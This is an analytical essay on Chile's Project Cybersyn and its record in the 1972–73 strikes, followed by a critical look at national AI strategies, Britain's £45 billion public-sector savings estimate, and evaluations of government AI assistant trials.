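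Estimates of how much of industry the system covered differ even more. According to Beer, about 400 enterprises, some 70 per cent of the industrial economy, were operating the system through the telex network around October 1972. Allende told Congress in May 1973 that it included 26.7 per cent of the nationalised industries, or just over 100 of them, which earned half the sector's revenue. Beer was probably counting enterprises that could send messages, and Allende those whose production the team had modelled to some degree. Allende's figure is the better guide to how many factories Cyberstride could have been monitoring, since the software was handling thirty indices in July.

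The March deadline does not seem to have been public, so it was not an overpromise. The earliest Chilean magazine articles on the project that Medina cites date from January and February 1973, after all four parts existed in some form. Beer's private targets grew faster than the system did. In a report of 14 October 1972 he wrote that the aim was to transform industrial management and make Chilean industry "fully effective in one year". The truck owners had just gone on strike. The telex machines were working, but the permanent software was four weeks from its first results and the operations room did not yet have a building.

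## Cybersyn in use and the dispute over its record

The truck owners went on strike in October 1972 because the government planned a state trucking company that would compete with them. Their association had 40,000 members. Shopkeepers, bank clerks, professional associations and some student and peasant groups joined the strike, which threatened to bring the economy to a halt. The government turned to the telex network, the only part of Project Cybersyn it ever used regularly.

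### The telex network in the October strike

Flores set up an emergency centre at CORFO with 20 telex machines. People around the country sent in reports of which roads were open, where fuel and raw materials were, and which trucks could still move. Officials in Santiago used these messages to send supplies where they thought the need was greatest. Beer estimated the traffic at 2,000 messages a day, more than one a minute, and called the noise "indescribable". Flores gave the same figure in a 2003 interview for *The State Machine*, Medina's doctoral thesis (2005), but this is only a weak check, since he and Beer had run the project together. Gustavo Silva, who was in charge of energy at CORFO, told Medina that the network let the government coordinate 200 loyal trucks against the 40,000 strikers.

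The forecasting software played no part in this. Its permanent version was not yet running, and it would have had no information about roads or trucks anyway. In his notes on Medina's book, Shalizi goes further and argues that the officials used no cybernetic principles at all. He thinks telegrams would have worked as well, and that telex's main advantage over the telephone was the written record it left.

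This is a little harsh. Flores had recruited his team from several state agencies, and he told Medina that in a crisis "I have people from the different places right there", each with their own contacts. A telegraph office would not have supplied those contacts. But Medina notes that many Chilean factories had telex before the project began, so the government would have had some of the network anyway.

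The best attempt to measure the effect is Edwards's *Networked Information and Industrial Output* (2026). He estimates that the strike cut industrial output by roughly 9 per cent. He used monthly figures for twenty sectors to predict how far output in each would fall when the trucks stopped, then compared the predictions with actual output. The four sectors the government had named as priorities did better than predicted by an average of 17 index points.

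Some of that could be due to chance, so Edwards compared the gap between priority and other sectors with the gaps produced by assigning the priority label at random. About one random assignment in ten gave a gap as large as the real one. Economists usually look for one in twenty or fewer, but with only four priority sectors the test could easily miss a real effect.

The cause of the gap is harder to establish. The sectors that held up best had state-owned enterprises, simple supply chains and the army's help with distribution, and with that help they might have done just as well without telex machines. In food and beverages, where coordination was most needed, priority status gave no measurable protection. Edwards calls the result "a partial vindication", which seems fair for the government's emergency effort as a whole, but his figures cannot separate the effect of the telex network from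 that of the army.

The strike ended with a political compromise, in which Allende brought three senior military officers into his cabinet. Shalizi thinks the network bought the government time and a better bargaining position, and this fits the evidence better than the popular story that computers broke the strike. Allende also made Flores minister of economics, which Flores attributed to his work during the strike. On 6 November, team member Herman Schwember wrote to Beer that their influence and power had "exceeded our best imagination".

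### How old the figures were

After the strike, CORFO's staff began condensing messages from across the country into a daily report, hand-delivered to the presidential palace. It had charts of production, transport and trouble spots, based on figures a few days old, whereas the government's earlier statistics had taken six months to collect. Staff were still producing these reports in September 1973. The reports were probably the most useful thing the project produced in normal operation, and people could have compiled them without a forecasting program.

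The software's figures were no more current. Raúl Espejo, the project's director, recalls in *Cybersyn, big data, variety engineering and governance* (Espejo, 2022) that data and reports arrived with a "few days of delay", which the team called "almost real time". Later admirers have described the data as simply real-time. A New Statesman article, for example, describes 500 telex machines sending real-time data to two mainframe computers, whereas Medina found one computer and one transmission a day.

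A delay of a few days matters little for monitoring whether a country is running out of foreign currency, but it can make the whole scheme useless for a factory. If the figures took three days to come back, a mill with two days to fix a thread shortage would get its alert too late, and workers on the shop floor would have noticed the shortage long before.

Managers therefore had little reason to send their figures promptly, and late figures delayed the alerts further. Medina reports that reminding managers to send data frustrated the team even more than the slow computer did. An alert also showed a manager only that something was wrong. He or an official at CORFO still had to find another supplier when most goods were scarce.

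*Diseñar la libertad, regular una nación* (Medina 2014), the Spanish edition of Medina's 2006 article, draws on interviews with the people who ran the software but describes no case in which an alert led a manager to prevent a loss. It does describe a favourable reception at one factory, Mademsa, which made electrical equipment. Its state-appointed manager, Raimundo Beca, charted the main production indices, and by his account the workers used them to argue for bonuses and to encourage collective effort. Beca was hardly a typical manager, since he was also a director of the state computer agency. When he left, Mademsa stopped all work on the system.

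The Mademsa case is encouraging, but workers who can earn a bonus through an index have the same reason Soviet managers had to understate what their factory can make. Nobody seems to have used the system long enough for this to become a problem.

Tomás Kohn, who modelled several of the textile mills, was gloomy by April 1973. He wrote to Beer that he had not met a single manager who was really motivated by the idea behind the project, and that few of the team understood it. Managers accepted the work as far as it made their existing methods more efficient. Kohn feared the result might be more bureaucracy.

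### Flores and Beer draw different lessons

The strike advanced Flores's career but lowered his expectations of the project. As a minister he faced a lack of foreign credit, falling copper prices, hoarding for the black market, the possibility of violence and runaway inflation, with prices rising by 183 per cent between March 1972 and March 1973. Cyberstride could report that a mill was producing less cloth, but it provided no information about these problems.

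Flores told Medina thirty years later that he had known the operations room was "not going to stop tanks and planes and bigger strikes". People who have lived through a coup tend to remember having expected it, so this is weak evidence of what he thought in 1972. His conduct at the time is better evidence. After becoming finance minister, he moved Kohn and another engineer, Jorge Barrientos, from Cybersyn to his ministry to work on the national finances. In February 1973 Beer complained that his relationship with Flores had "almost wholly collapsed".

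However, Schwember reported to Beer in November 1972 that Flores, the new minister, still hoped to win support with "a certain myth" around his scientific qualifications. A computer project can help a politician in this way even if it has no practical use.

Beer's expectations, by contrast, grew. On 6 November 1972 he telexed Espejo that they were "only beginning the reformation of the whole process of government", and that the full idea was "two orders of magnitude bigger" than Cybersyn, or about a hundred times. In December he drafted a plan to extend cybernetic regulation from production to distribution and consumption. Cybersyn became one input to a much larger scheme that started with the Chilean people and ended with the Ministry of Economics.

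The larger scheme included Project Cyberfolk. Beer wanted to put meters in a sample of homes so that people watching a political speech on television could signal whether they were pleased or displeased, and the government or the studio would see the result at once. He hoped this would let the government respond to the public instead of repressing dissent. The team built only a handful of prototypes, and Beer said little about how the signals would travel, which would have determined whether officials could trace an unfavourable reading to a particular household. His paper on the meters dates from March 1972, so his ambitions had begun to extend beyond the factories well before the strike.

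Some of Beer's colleagues thought him politically unrealistic. Espejo wrote to him in May 1973 that ideological problems were secondary for the government in the short run, and that the team could cut bureaucracy by using its models to find practical economic solutions. Beer thought this technocratic. He disliked having no contact with most of the staff who had joined after the strike, and considered resigning.

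Both men could find support for their views in the events of October. Flores had seen a network help the government through a crisis that the network could not resolve. Beer had seen ministers act on fresh information for the first time and concluded that they needed more of it. But the strike was evidence only that the telex machines and the people reading them were useful. It gave Beer no reason to think that the software could regulate factories, let alone consumption.

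### Big Brother and the people's tools

The public heard about Cybersyn mainly in early 1973, and much of the coverage was hostile. The Chilean news weekly *Ercilla* ran an article called "Mr. Beer's Big Brother", a reference to the dictator in George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. The right-wing magazine *Qué Pasa* told its readers that Allende's coalition was controlling them by computer. In Britain, *New Scientist* and the radical magazine *Science for People* criticised the system as too centralised.

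Herb Grosch, an American computer expert who had advised Chile's previous government, wrote to *New Scientist* that he did not believe Beer's team could have built such a model in a few months with primitive equipment. He also called the whole concept beastly and was glad that it was still only a bad dream.

The surveillance charge was wrong about the system that existed. The program monitored factories, not individuals, and in May 1973 it covered only about a quarter of the nationalised enterprises. Much like the CIA analysts who read Soviet cyberneticians, *Qué Pasa* mistook an ambitious design for a working system.

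The charge was much stronger as a worry about what the system might become. The government had just used the network to resist a strike, and the staff in Santiago were already denying factories the private interval that Beer had designed. Beer himself warned in April 1973 that his tools could become instruments of oppression if an old system of government adopted them piecemeal. That year the repressive governments of Brazil and South Africa invited him to build similar systems. By his account, members of Chile's opposition parties also sent congratulations on the design but left out the part about the workers.

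Beer had answered critics in a February 1973 lecture, saying that he was making "the maximum effort towards the devolution of power" and had designed "the people's tools" in consultation with Chilean workers. He had urged the government to feature Cybersyn in its propaganda, and in his speeches he credited Chile's best scientists without mentioning his British colleagues. At his request, the folk singer Ángel Parra wrote a song for the factories, "Litany for a Computer and a Baby About to Be Born".

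The claim about consulting workers described existing practice, so it could be checked, and most of the evidence contradicts it. The engineers had instructions to build each factory's model with its workers, but Kohn told Medina that they often condescended to the workers or ignored them and dealt directly with management. *cybernetics and planned economies* (2018) quotes a *New Yorker* passage in which one engineer called the modelling "fairly technocratic" and "top down", and said it did not involve talking to the man at the spinning machine. Engineers also played down the project's politics to avoid trouble on the shop floor. The team prepared training courses for workers, but events cut them short before they had any effect, and most workers never learned that the system existed.

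Some managers may not have noticed Cybersyn either. In 2003 Medina visited Vicente Poblete, the former general manager of the Yarur textile mill, because Yarur was among the first factories the team connected. Poblete did not remember the computer system. He was an old man by then and had spent 744 days in a prison camp after the coup, so his memory is not conclusive evidence, but he did remember other things about running the mill.

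Even Beer's design reflected a narrow idea of who counted as a worker. The large buttons in the operations room were a real attempt to open it to people without office training. But Beer also said they would remove the "girl" who sat between the men and the machinery, even though typists were workers too.

Beer pressed for more than his engineers delivered, writing to Allende that workers should learn to build the models themselves instead of relying on experts. Schwember argued in a 1977 paper that workers needed channels for feedback but should also learn to accept expert advice, and to demand it when they needed it. The project mostly followed Schwember's view. Beer's public statements were therefore misleading about what was happening, although they honestly described what he wanted.

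### The second strike and the coup

In August 1973 the truck owners struck again. The government again used the telex network to find available trucks, supplies and open roads, but this time its opponents attacked the trucks, buses and trains that kept running. By the middle of the month 20 people had died. The attacks limited the network's usefulness, because drivers could be attacked even on roads reported open.

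On 8 September Allende asked the team to move the operations room to the presidential palace. Medina says his reasons are unclear and suggests he may have been willing to try anything. Shalizi, citing her book, thinks Allende wanted to be closer to the centre of the telex network. Shalizi's explanation is more plausible, since the network had twice helped Allende and nobody had yet used the room to manage anything. Three days later the armed forces overthrew him, and he died in the palace.

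Espejo and a colleague, Gabriel Toro, left CORFO's headquarters on the day of the coup with four packages of project documents. Officers of the new regime tried several times to understand the system, failed, and dismantled the operations room.

### What people have concluded

Medina calls Cybersyn neither a complete failure nor a success. She credits it with helping the government survive the October strike and follow the economy with recent figures. Her main criticism is that the engineers were modelling production in an economy that kept changing, while inflation, shortages, strikes and American pressure increasingly determined what factories could do. She also thinks the system tended to reinforce the relations between managers and workers that it was supposed to change.

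Espejo concedes that the operations room offered plenty of information and few ways to send out decisions, but he says that critics who concentrate on the technology miss the project's main contribution, Beer's five-level model of organisation. After the coup he moved to Britain, where he and his students developed Cyberstride into a program called Cyberfilter. He found that companies such as Hoechst and 3M cared less about the program than about help in understanding their own structure. This is some evidence that the model was useful to managers, but Espejo made his living by providing that help, and the model's usefulness to a chemicals company does not show that it could run a country's industry.

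From the left, Jacobin's *The Misadventures of Cybersyn* (2024) calls the project a "masterful branding effort". It argues that a small faction in Allende's coalition used the Yarur workers' strike of 1971 to make the scheme central to economic policy and strengthen its own position. Schwember's letters show that members of the team cared about influence and image. The branding explanation fits less well with October 1972, when the network was useful before most Chileans had heard of the project.

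Shalizi thinks a finished Cybersyn would have been an early "dashboard", a display that tracks a set of indicators and flags unusual changes, and this is probably the best estimate. Such a display can be helpful if the indicators are the right ones and somebody can act on them. He denies that Cybersyn was a planning system or could have replaced the market, because it had no means of deciding what each factory should make or who should receive it. Beer might have answered that he designed it to regulate industry and leave such decisions to people, but those people would still have needed some way to make them.

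Cybersyn's most important promise was that daily information and prompt alerts would let the state keep its industries stable while the factories largely ran themselves. To test this, the team would have needed reliable daily figures from most of the enterprises, alerts that arrived in time to be useful, and a comparison with similar enterprises outside the system. The project never got that far. The permanent software ran for ten months before the coup, the simulator stayed experimental, and nobody could have separated the effect of an alert from the effects of inflation and strikes.

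Neither the fall in Chilean production in 1973 nor the telex network's record in October 1972 shows whether cybernetic regulation would have worked. But people saw the late figures, the indifferent managers, the missing consultation and the loss of the factories' private interval while the government was still in office, so the coup does not excuse these faults. With more time, the team might have corrected them, but managers might just as easily have gone on ignoring the alerts, or learned to manipulate the figures once something depended on them.

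The closest thing to a second trial was in Uruguay in the late 1980s, where the engineer Victor Ganón and his team used the Chilean forecasting method to track indicators for President Julio María Sanguinetti's office. Espejo was impressed and thought the system had influenced national decisions. But he told Ganón that he could find no sign of Beer's model in the results, and that the project had become an executive information system that did not change the balance of power between the government and companies. The project showed that a president could use the software in peacetime, but it did not test the larger idea.

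## What national AI strategies promise and where their figures come from

Viktor Glushkov told the head of the Soviet government in secret that computers would bring gains of 100 billion roubles, so outsiders could not ask how he had reached the figure. In January 2025 the British government published an estimate that digital technology, much of it artificial intelligence (AI), could bring the public sector more than £45 billion a year in savings and extra productivity. MPs, peers and journalists have since been asking how officials calculated it, and the answers make it possible to break the figure into its parts.

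Of the five countries below, only Britain has put a national figure on what AI could save in government.

### What five governments promise

Britain published its strategy, the 50-action AI Opportunities Action Plan, in the same month as the savings estimate. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, said that nobody should spend time on a task that digital technology or AI could do better and faster, and promised to send AI teams into every department, according to Computer Weekly's *Will the government be able to achieve its £45bn savings target*. Ministers have added to the plan since. HM Treasury published *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* (2026) in August, and its *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), from October, promises the opportunities of AI "in every postcode".

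In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, *Winning the Race*, the White House recommended that federal agencies give advanced language models, and training in them, to all employees whose work could benefit. The aim was to serve the public more efficiently, but the White House did not estimate any savings.

China's State Council, the country's cabinet, issued its "AI Plus" guideline in August 2025. It sets targets for smart devices and AI agents (programs that carry out tasks for a user) to reach a "penetration rate" of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. Public administration is one of six areas the guideline covers.

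Vladimir Putin approved a revised Russian strategy in February 2024. The strategy projects that by 2030 AI will add at least 11.2 trillion roubles to national output and at least 80 per cent of workers will have AI skills, up from 5 per cent in 2022.

Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, made the boldest promise about decisions. In September 2025 he presented an AI system named Diella as a member of his cabinet and said it would gradually take over the awarding of public contracts and make them entirely free of corruption. Diella was already an assistant on the government's website, where it helped citizens obtain documents, but choosing between bidders is much harder. Rama's announcement therefore fits the definition of an overpromise, unless his government had an undisclosed system for awarding contracts.

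| Country | Promise or report | Date | Money attached | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Fully digitise public services | None | Over £45 billion a year | Vision |
| Britain | Savings and efficiencies of at least 5 per cent in every department | 2028–29 | Almost £14 billion from public services | Budgeted plan |
| Britain | AI computing capacity rose from 2 to 21 exaflops | 2025 | None | Reported result |
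| United States | Language models for federal staff who could use them | None | None | Vision |
| China | Smart devices and agents reach 70, then 90 per cent penetration | 2027 and 2030 | None | Dated target, no budget |
| Russia | AI adds 11.2 trillion roubles to output | 2030 | A gain to the economy, not to the budget | Dated target, no budget |
| Albania | An AI system awards public contracts | None | None | Vision |

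The largest British figure belongs to the vision and the smaller one to the budget. The public heard mostly about the larger. The UK government's *Archaic tech sees public sector miss £45 billion annual savings*, the press release that launched the estimate, called the whole sum "savings", and Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, called it a "jackpot". DSIT's *State of digital government review* (2025), where the estimate appeared, has a more careful phrase, "unrealised savings and productivity benefits". (DSIT is the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.)

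Officials had a serious case for spending more on technology. The Stack, a technology news site, reported that some departments still ran more than 500 paper-based services and that contractors cost three times as much as civil servants. It also reported that the consultancy Bain & Company delivered the review in which the government made these complaints about contractors and consultants.

### How officials reached £45 billion

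DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2025), a minister's written answer to a question in Parliament, gave the first breakdown in April 2025. Automating routine tasks would bring £36 billion, moving services online £4 billion, and reducing fraud with digital checks £6 billion. Automation accounts for nearly four-fifths of the resulting £46 billion, which differs from the stated total presumably because of rounding.

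To estimate how much civil service work AI could do, officials started with data on 350,000 jobs, as a minister explained in September 2025 in DSIT's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They divided the work in each job into routine and non-routine tasks. Government Transformation's *Government estimates AI could do 62% of administrative assistant's work* reports some of the results, which Politico obtained through freedom of information requests. Administrative assistants, the most junior grade, spent 62 per cent of their time on routine tasks. The share ranged from 48 down to 23 per cent in three middle grades and was zero for senior civil servants.

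Officials then had to decide how much of this work a machine could do. DSIT told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee that it had assumed "100 percent of routine tasks and 10 percent of non-routine tasks", as quoted by Fudzilla, a technology news site. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, put the figure for routine tasks to Nick Davies of the Institute for Government, a think tank, at a hearing recorded in its *Oral evidence* (2025). Davies replied that he did not know what a routine task was, or whether the government knew.

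According to DSIT's method note, quoted in Verdict, the analysis looked only at whether tasks were routine and "does not assess the current feasibility" of automating them with existing AI. The 100 per cent figure is therefore not a finding about AI. Some routine tasks, such as sorting post or letting visitors into a building, are hard to hand to a language model. But AI has improved a great deal since officials made the estimate, and 10 per cent may now be too low for non-routine work such as drafting and analysis. The errors could partly cancel out, but only by chance.

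Neither minister explained who had sorted the tasks. In a later study with a DSIT author, Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2025) did describe their method, which others could repeat. They took adverts for 193,497 civil service vacancies over six years, with about eight tasks per vacancy, and had a language model score how exposed each of the 1.5 million tasks was to AI. But a job advert describes what a manager wants from an applicant, which may differ from what the employee does each day, and using AI on a highly exposed task may not save any money.

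The next step was to convert the time saved into money. In a note to the committee, the digital government minister, Feryal Clark, wrote that AI could reduce "baseline spend" by 31 per cent. Such conversions usually value an hour saved at what the employee costs, as Verdict did for a much smaller claim. When 20,000 civil servants tried Microsoft's Copilot assistant, the government said the time they saved equalled a full year's work by 1,130 people. Verdict valued that at about £50 million, or £44,000 a person. At the same rate, £36 billion would pay for a year's work by about 800,000 people.

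Finally, officials scaled up the civil service result to the whole public sector, which employs about six million people. Computer Weekly reports that the underlying analysis also covered the National Health Service (NHS) and the police, but the ministers' answers refer to civil service data. The 350,000 jobs are about 6 per cent of the public sector workforce. Most public employees do jobs such as nursing, teaching, caring and policing, which are very different from the work of an administrative assistant in Whitehall.

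Clark described £36 billion as the conservative end of a range that went up to £72 billion. This range probably explains why the review gives "over £45 billion" as "4-7%" of public spending, when a single sum can only be one percentage of the total. Total public spending is about £1.2 trillion a year, so £46 billion is just under 4 per cent of it, and the £82 billion that results from using the upper figure for automation is just under 7 per cent.

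### How the total moves

If the 31 per cent cut follows directly from the two automation assumptions, routine tasks must take up about 23 per cent of paid time, because all of that plus a tenth of the remaining 77 per cent comes to about 31 per cent. DSIT's actual calculation was surely more detailed than this rough reconstruction, so the table below shows how sensitive the result is and does not replace the official estimate. The last column adds the £10 billion for online services and fraud.

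| Routine tasks automated | Non-routine tasks automated | Share of paid time saved | Automation saving | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 31% | £36 billion | £46 billion |
| 100% | 20% | 39% | £45 billion | £55 billion |
| 100% | 0% | 23% | £27 billion | £37 billion |
| 50% | 10% | 19% | £22 billion | £32 billion |
| 50% | 0% | 12% | £14 billion | £24 billion |

The 10 per cent allowance for non-routine work contributes about £9 billion because that work takes up most of the time. The sum is almost as much as online services and fraud prevention contribute together.

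Scaling up from the civil service to the whole public sector matters at least as much. If the £36 billion were spread evenly over six million public employees, each would save £6,000 a year, and the half a million civil servants would save £3 billion. The other £33 billion would come from people whose jobs the civil service data do not describe. If those people saved half as much each, the automation saving would fall from £36 billion to about £20 billion.

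Saving staff time lowers a department's wage bill only if the department employs fewer people. Davies told the committee that £45 billion of real reductions would be very hard to achieve without large job cuts or less investment in infrastructure, although service improvements worth that much were more achievable. Rachel Reeves, as chancellor, said the government could cut 10,000 civil service posts, which at Verdict's rate would save about £440 million, far less than £45 billion.

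DSIT expected "a sizable proportion" of the benefits to be cashable, but gave no number. If departments turned a quarter of the saved time into smaller wage bills, £9 billion of the £36 billion would be cash savings. The rest might still be valuable, as shorter queues or better letters, but it would not free up money for the government to spend.

### What the estimate left out

The £45 billion is a gross figure. DSIT said in its April 2025 answer that achieving it would take "substantial, bespoke investment" and that officials were still working out how much. In March 2026 the chair of the Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, wrote a letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI efficiencies* (2026), that listed some of the costs, including licences, training, cyber security and maintenance. He asked how officials had allowed for them, and complained that the government's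 latest roadmap gave little detail on how and by when the gains would arrive.

Clark's note also said that the estimated benefits had no "specific timeframe" and would come "over the long term". Giles Wilkes of the Institute for Government pointed out that the estimate leaves out the new demand that saving labour on a task often creates. If officials can answer a letter in half the time, they may receive more letters, or their managers may ask for longer replies.

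Laura Gilbert, who had led AI work inside government, told MPs that the method was "perfectly good" but that the result was "a guess", because such things are difficult to measure. She expected some gains to come quickly, but thought many others would each take a team a year or more to save 1 per cent. She did not expect anyone ever to announce that the £45 billion had been saved. Richard Pope, a consultant and former civil servant who appeared at the same hearing, wondered whether ministers had limited their options by treating AI as the same thing as savings, when better design and ordinary digital services could also save money.

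An earlier British estimate was easier to check because it covered one identifiable kind of spending. The Government Digital Service's *The Digital Efficiency report* (2012) estimated that moving transactions such as licences and tax returns online could save £1.7–1.8 billion, between a fifth and a third of the £6–9 billion the government spent on them each year. An auditor could later compare that spending with the forecast, whereas checking a forecast for "public sector productivity" would first require agreement on how to measure it.

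### What the Treasury put in its budget

The Treasury did not build its plans on the £45 billion figure. In June 2025 an MP asked why it was missing from that month's Spending Review, which set departments' budgets. The chief secretary to the Treasury replied in July, in HM Treasury's *Public Sector* (2025), that it was "a long-term estimate of the potential benefits". Departments would instead deliver savings and efficiencies of at least 5 per cent by 2028–29. Later that month the Treasury said it had made no central assessment of what AI would cost and save in each public service.

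The budgeted figures are much smaller. The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS) counts almost £14 billion of efficiency gains in public services by 2028–29, less than a third of the £45 billion. The NHS would provide £9 billion of these gains. The departments do not rely on AI for all of them. The health department's plan, for example, also involves keeping staff longer and reducing sickness absence. Davies put the departments' total lower still, at £8–9 billion, and called it "much more reasonable". He found that about three-quarters of the plans mentioned AI, but that they were vague about how much each project would save.

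These smaller figures are also better defined. The UK government's *Departmental Efficiency Plans* give them year by year, after subtracting investment. The NHS is to gain £2.8 billion in 2026–27, £5.7 billion the year after and £8.95 billion in 2028–29, with separate amounts for planned operations, emergency and community care, mental health and primary care. A hospital manager can fail to meet a figure this specific, which gives people a reason to keep it modest.

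Britain's large public figure is not binding, but a smaller one is binding on departments. The Soviet arrangement was similar. The Party Congress endorsed the name of OGAS in 1971, but the Politburo had already decided in private which parts to pay for. In Britain, however, MPs could ask in public why the two figures did not match, and they got an answer within days.

### Counting adoption

China's main target measures how widely people use AI, not whether they get better services from it. Russia's target for workers' skills has the same weakness. A ministry can raise either number by handing out software or running a short course. Soviet ministries similarly counted every computer system they had introduced, including those that barely worked.

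Britain's progress reports mix results with promises. In January 2026 DSIT announced that the government had met its commitments on 38 of the plan's 50 actions. An action may consist of setting up a body or publishing a policy, so the score measures how much officials have done. The accompanying summary, DSIT's *AI Opportunities Action Plan* (2026), lists £68 billion of pledged investment, five designated zones for data centres and 200,000 students on AI-related courses. Listing pledged investment among results makes one promise look like the fulfilment of another.

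The firmest item in the summary is computing capacity, which rose from 2 to 21 exaflops between 2024 and 2025, with a target of 420 for 2030. (An exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second.) The machines exist, so the result is real, but it measures an input rather than an outcome. The CIA's analysts blurred the same distinction when they took Soviet computer centres as evidence of a computerised economy.

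In March 2026 an MP asked what progress the government had made on the review that contained the £45 billion estimate. The minister's reply, DSIT's *Electronic Government* (2026), mentions a new app, a digital card for armed forces veterans and 13.2 million people who had proved their identity online. Adoption figures like the last one are reasonable in the first year or two, because nobody can benefit from a service that nobody uses, and benefits take longer to measure. They become misleading when a government presents them as progress towards a financial promise.

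### Rivals as a reason

The American plan relies most openly on a rival. It opens by describing a race for global dominance in AI, which it says the United States must win as it won the space race. A similar fear drove the cybernetics scare of 1962. The fear has a much stronger basis now, because China has strong AI companies whose products anyone can test, whereas the CIA in 1962 was reading about a network that nobody had built.

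The White House justified putting AI in civilian agencies on grounds of efficiency, and invoked competition mainly for research, infrastructure, exports and defence. Competition with China is no reason to expect a benefits office to save money, and the plan does not claim that it is. China's guideline names no rival and says AI should benefit humanity.

British ministers have sometimes declined to describe AI as a race. "We shouldn't try to outrun the US or China", the technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said of data centres in January 2026, according to The Stack's *Gov AI action plan turns one, what have they done so far*. In the review, the sentence before the £45 billion figure is about a fall in Britain's own public sector productivity, not a rival. Davies accepted that the pandemic had reduced productivity but told MPs that this was no basis for a £45 billion figure.

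Rivalry explains the urgency of these strategies and some of their spending, but the savings figures came from officials and consultants.

### Doubts and tests

The American plan acknowledges that people poorly understand the inner workings of the most advanced AI systems, and that developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer. This bears directly on promises like Albania's, because an official who awards contracts or benefits has to give reasons. The plan also recommends measuring how much AI raises productivity on realistic tasks.

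In Britain, Clark admitted in a note that DSIT needed to strengthen its method, and promised peer-reviewed research. According to the method note, each organisation should assess its own position, including how modern its computer systems were. These cautions appeared in correspondence and technical notes some months after the press release.

In June, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) named hype as one of four barriers to digital government and gave the unsupported £45 billion claim as the example. The MPs on the committee concluded that the government lacked a detailed, measurable plan. They recommended a public framework for judging digital spending, with yearly reports from each department.

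Responsibility for the figure has become less clear since the government decided in 2026 to abolish DSIT, the department that set it. The decision came two years after the government moved its digital staff to DSIT from the Cabinet Office. Onwurah warned, in Civil Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns*, that the change would take time and resources away from policy work. Her committee had already found that the 2024 move caused delays. The government still makes the promise. In December 2026 the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced the first winners of a scheme for British AI companies.

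In a review of its digital spending, the UK government promised to help departments develop outcome measures and evaluation plans for the projects it funded in 2025, and to use the results when it sets budgets in the 2027 spending review. This is the most useful test in the British documents. If departments do it properly, the Treasury will be able to see which projects saved money and stop paying for the others. The commitment covers only funded projects, so even complete results would leave most of the £45 billion untested.

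## What governments have got from AI, and how far the historical comparison holds

In the last three months of 2024, 20,000 British government staff tried Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that drafts documents, searches files and summarises meetings. Users said it saved them 26 minutes a day on average. The UK government's June 2025 press release, *Landmark government trial shows AI could save civil servants nearly 2 weeks*, converted this to nearly two working weeks a year and mentioned it alongside the promised £45 billion. Departments have since published more careful trials, and auditors and MPs have examined the conditions in which the tools must work.

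### What the trials measured

The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) explains how officials arrived at the figure of 26 minutes saved a day. They asked users to choose a range for the time they saved each day, from under five minutes to over an hour. They then averaged the midpoints of the chosen ranges, counting the highest range as 60 minutes. They did not time users' work or compare it with that of a group without Copilot.

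Only 7,115 people answered the survey. The government's other headline figure, that the trial saved a year's work by 1,130 people, seems to be based on all 20,000 people in the trial saving the average amount. Thirteen days each for 20,000 people is 260,000 days, or 1,130 years of 230 working days. If the people who did not answer had saved nothing, the average would fall to about 9 minutes a day. That assumption is too harsh, because about 80 per cent of licence holders were using Copilot at least once a month, but people who like a tool are probably more willing to fill in a survey about it.

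The Department for Business and Trade measured time savings more strictly. It gave out 1,000 licences, about 700 to volunteers and 300 to staff chosen at random, and asked the licence holders to log every task they did with Copilot for a week. Its analysts then deducted the time people spent on output they never used, and on tasks they did only because they had Copilot. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) reports small savings on most tasks, with the largest on writing, but scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot. The analysts found no evidence that the savings had raised productivity, and colleagues without licences had noticed no improvement. Only about a third of the licence holders returned a diary, and the analysts interviewed only six of those colleagues, so they could have missed a modest improvement.

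The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) has the best comparison of users and non-users among the British trials of AI assistants. Its analysts surveyed 1,716 users and 2,535 staff without licences, adjusted for grade, type of job and enthusiasm for AI, and estimated that Copilot saved users 19 minutes a day. That is probably an average over eight routine tasks, not their sum, since the estimated savings on searching for information and writing emails were 26 and 25 minutes. The department gave out licences first come, first served, often to people whom managers or colleagues had put forward, and it had no measurements from before the trial. It also left out jobcentre staff, who deal with most of the public it serves.

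Random assignment removes much of this doubt. At the Central Bank of Ireland, 143 staff first did an exercise unaided, and the researchers then chose at random who would use AI for the next one. Fitzpatrick, Kelly and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* that staff answering questions about insurers' published reports took 33 minutes with AI and 50 without. Graders who did not know which answers came from AI users gave those answers higher scores, and the staff who had done worst unaided gained most. On a second exercise, analysing a large set of insurance data, AI users scored 32.3 out of 40 and the others 36.5. The others had a spreadsheet with summary tables already set up, which is well suited to counting.

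*A Task-Based Approach to Generative AI* (Marsal and Perkowski, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Slovakia's central bank, which found large improvements in quality and efficiency. Programmers may have gained even more. *Cross-government AI trial finds daily 56-minute time-saving per official* (Markson, 2025) describes a trial of coding assistants by more than 1,000 technical staff in 50 British government bodies.

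The clearest improvement in an office's output comes from Brazil. *The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (2026) compares two government units before and after they adopted AI together with a structured method for using it. An internal control office, which checks how other officials handle their work, cleared its backlog, a result an inspector can check. It also issued nearly eight times as many notices warning managers about practices that had led to irregularities. It produced almost the same number of documents per case as before, so the staff had not just generated more paper. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effect of AI from that of the training that came with it, or of anything else that changed that year.

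| Trial | Who took part | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government Digital Service | 20,000 staff, of whom 7,115 answered | Nobody | 26 minutes a day saved |
| Department for Business and Trade | 1,000 staff, of whom 32 per cent kept a diary | A few colleagues without licences | Small savings, no evidence of higher productivity |
| Department for Work and Pensions | 1,716 users | 2,535 staff without licences | 19 minutes a day saved |
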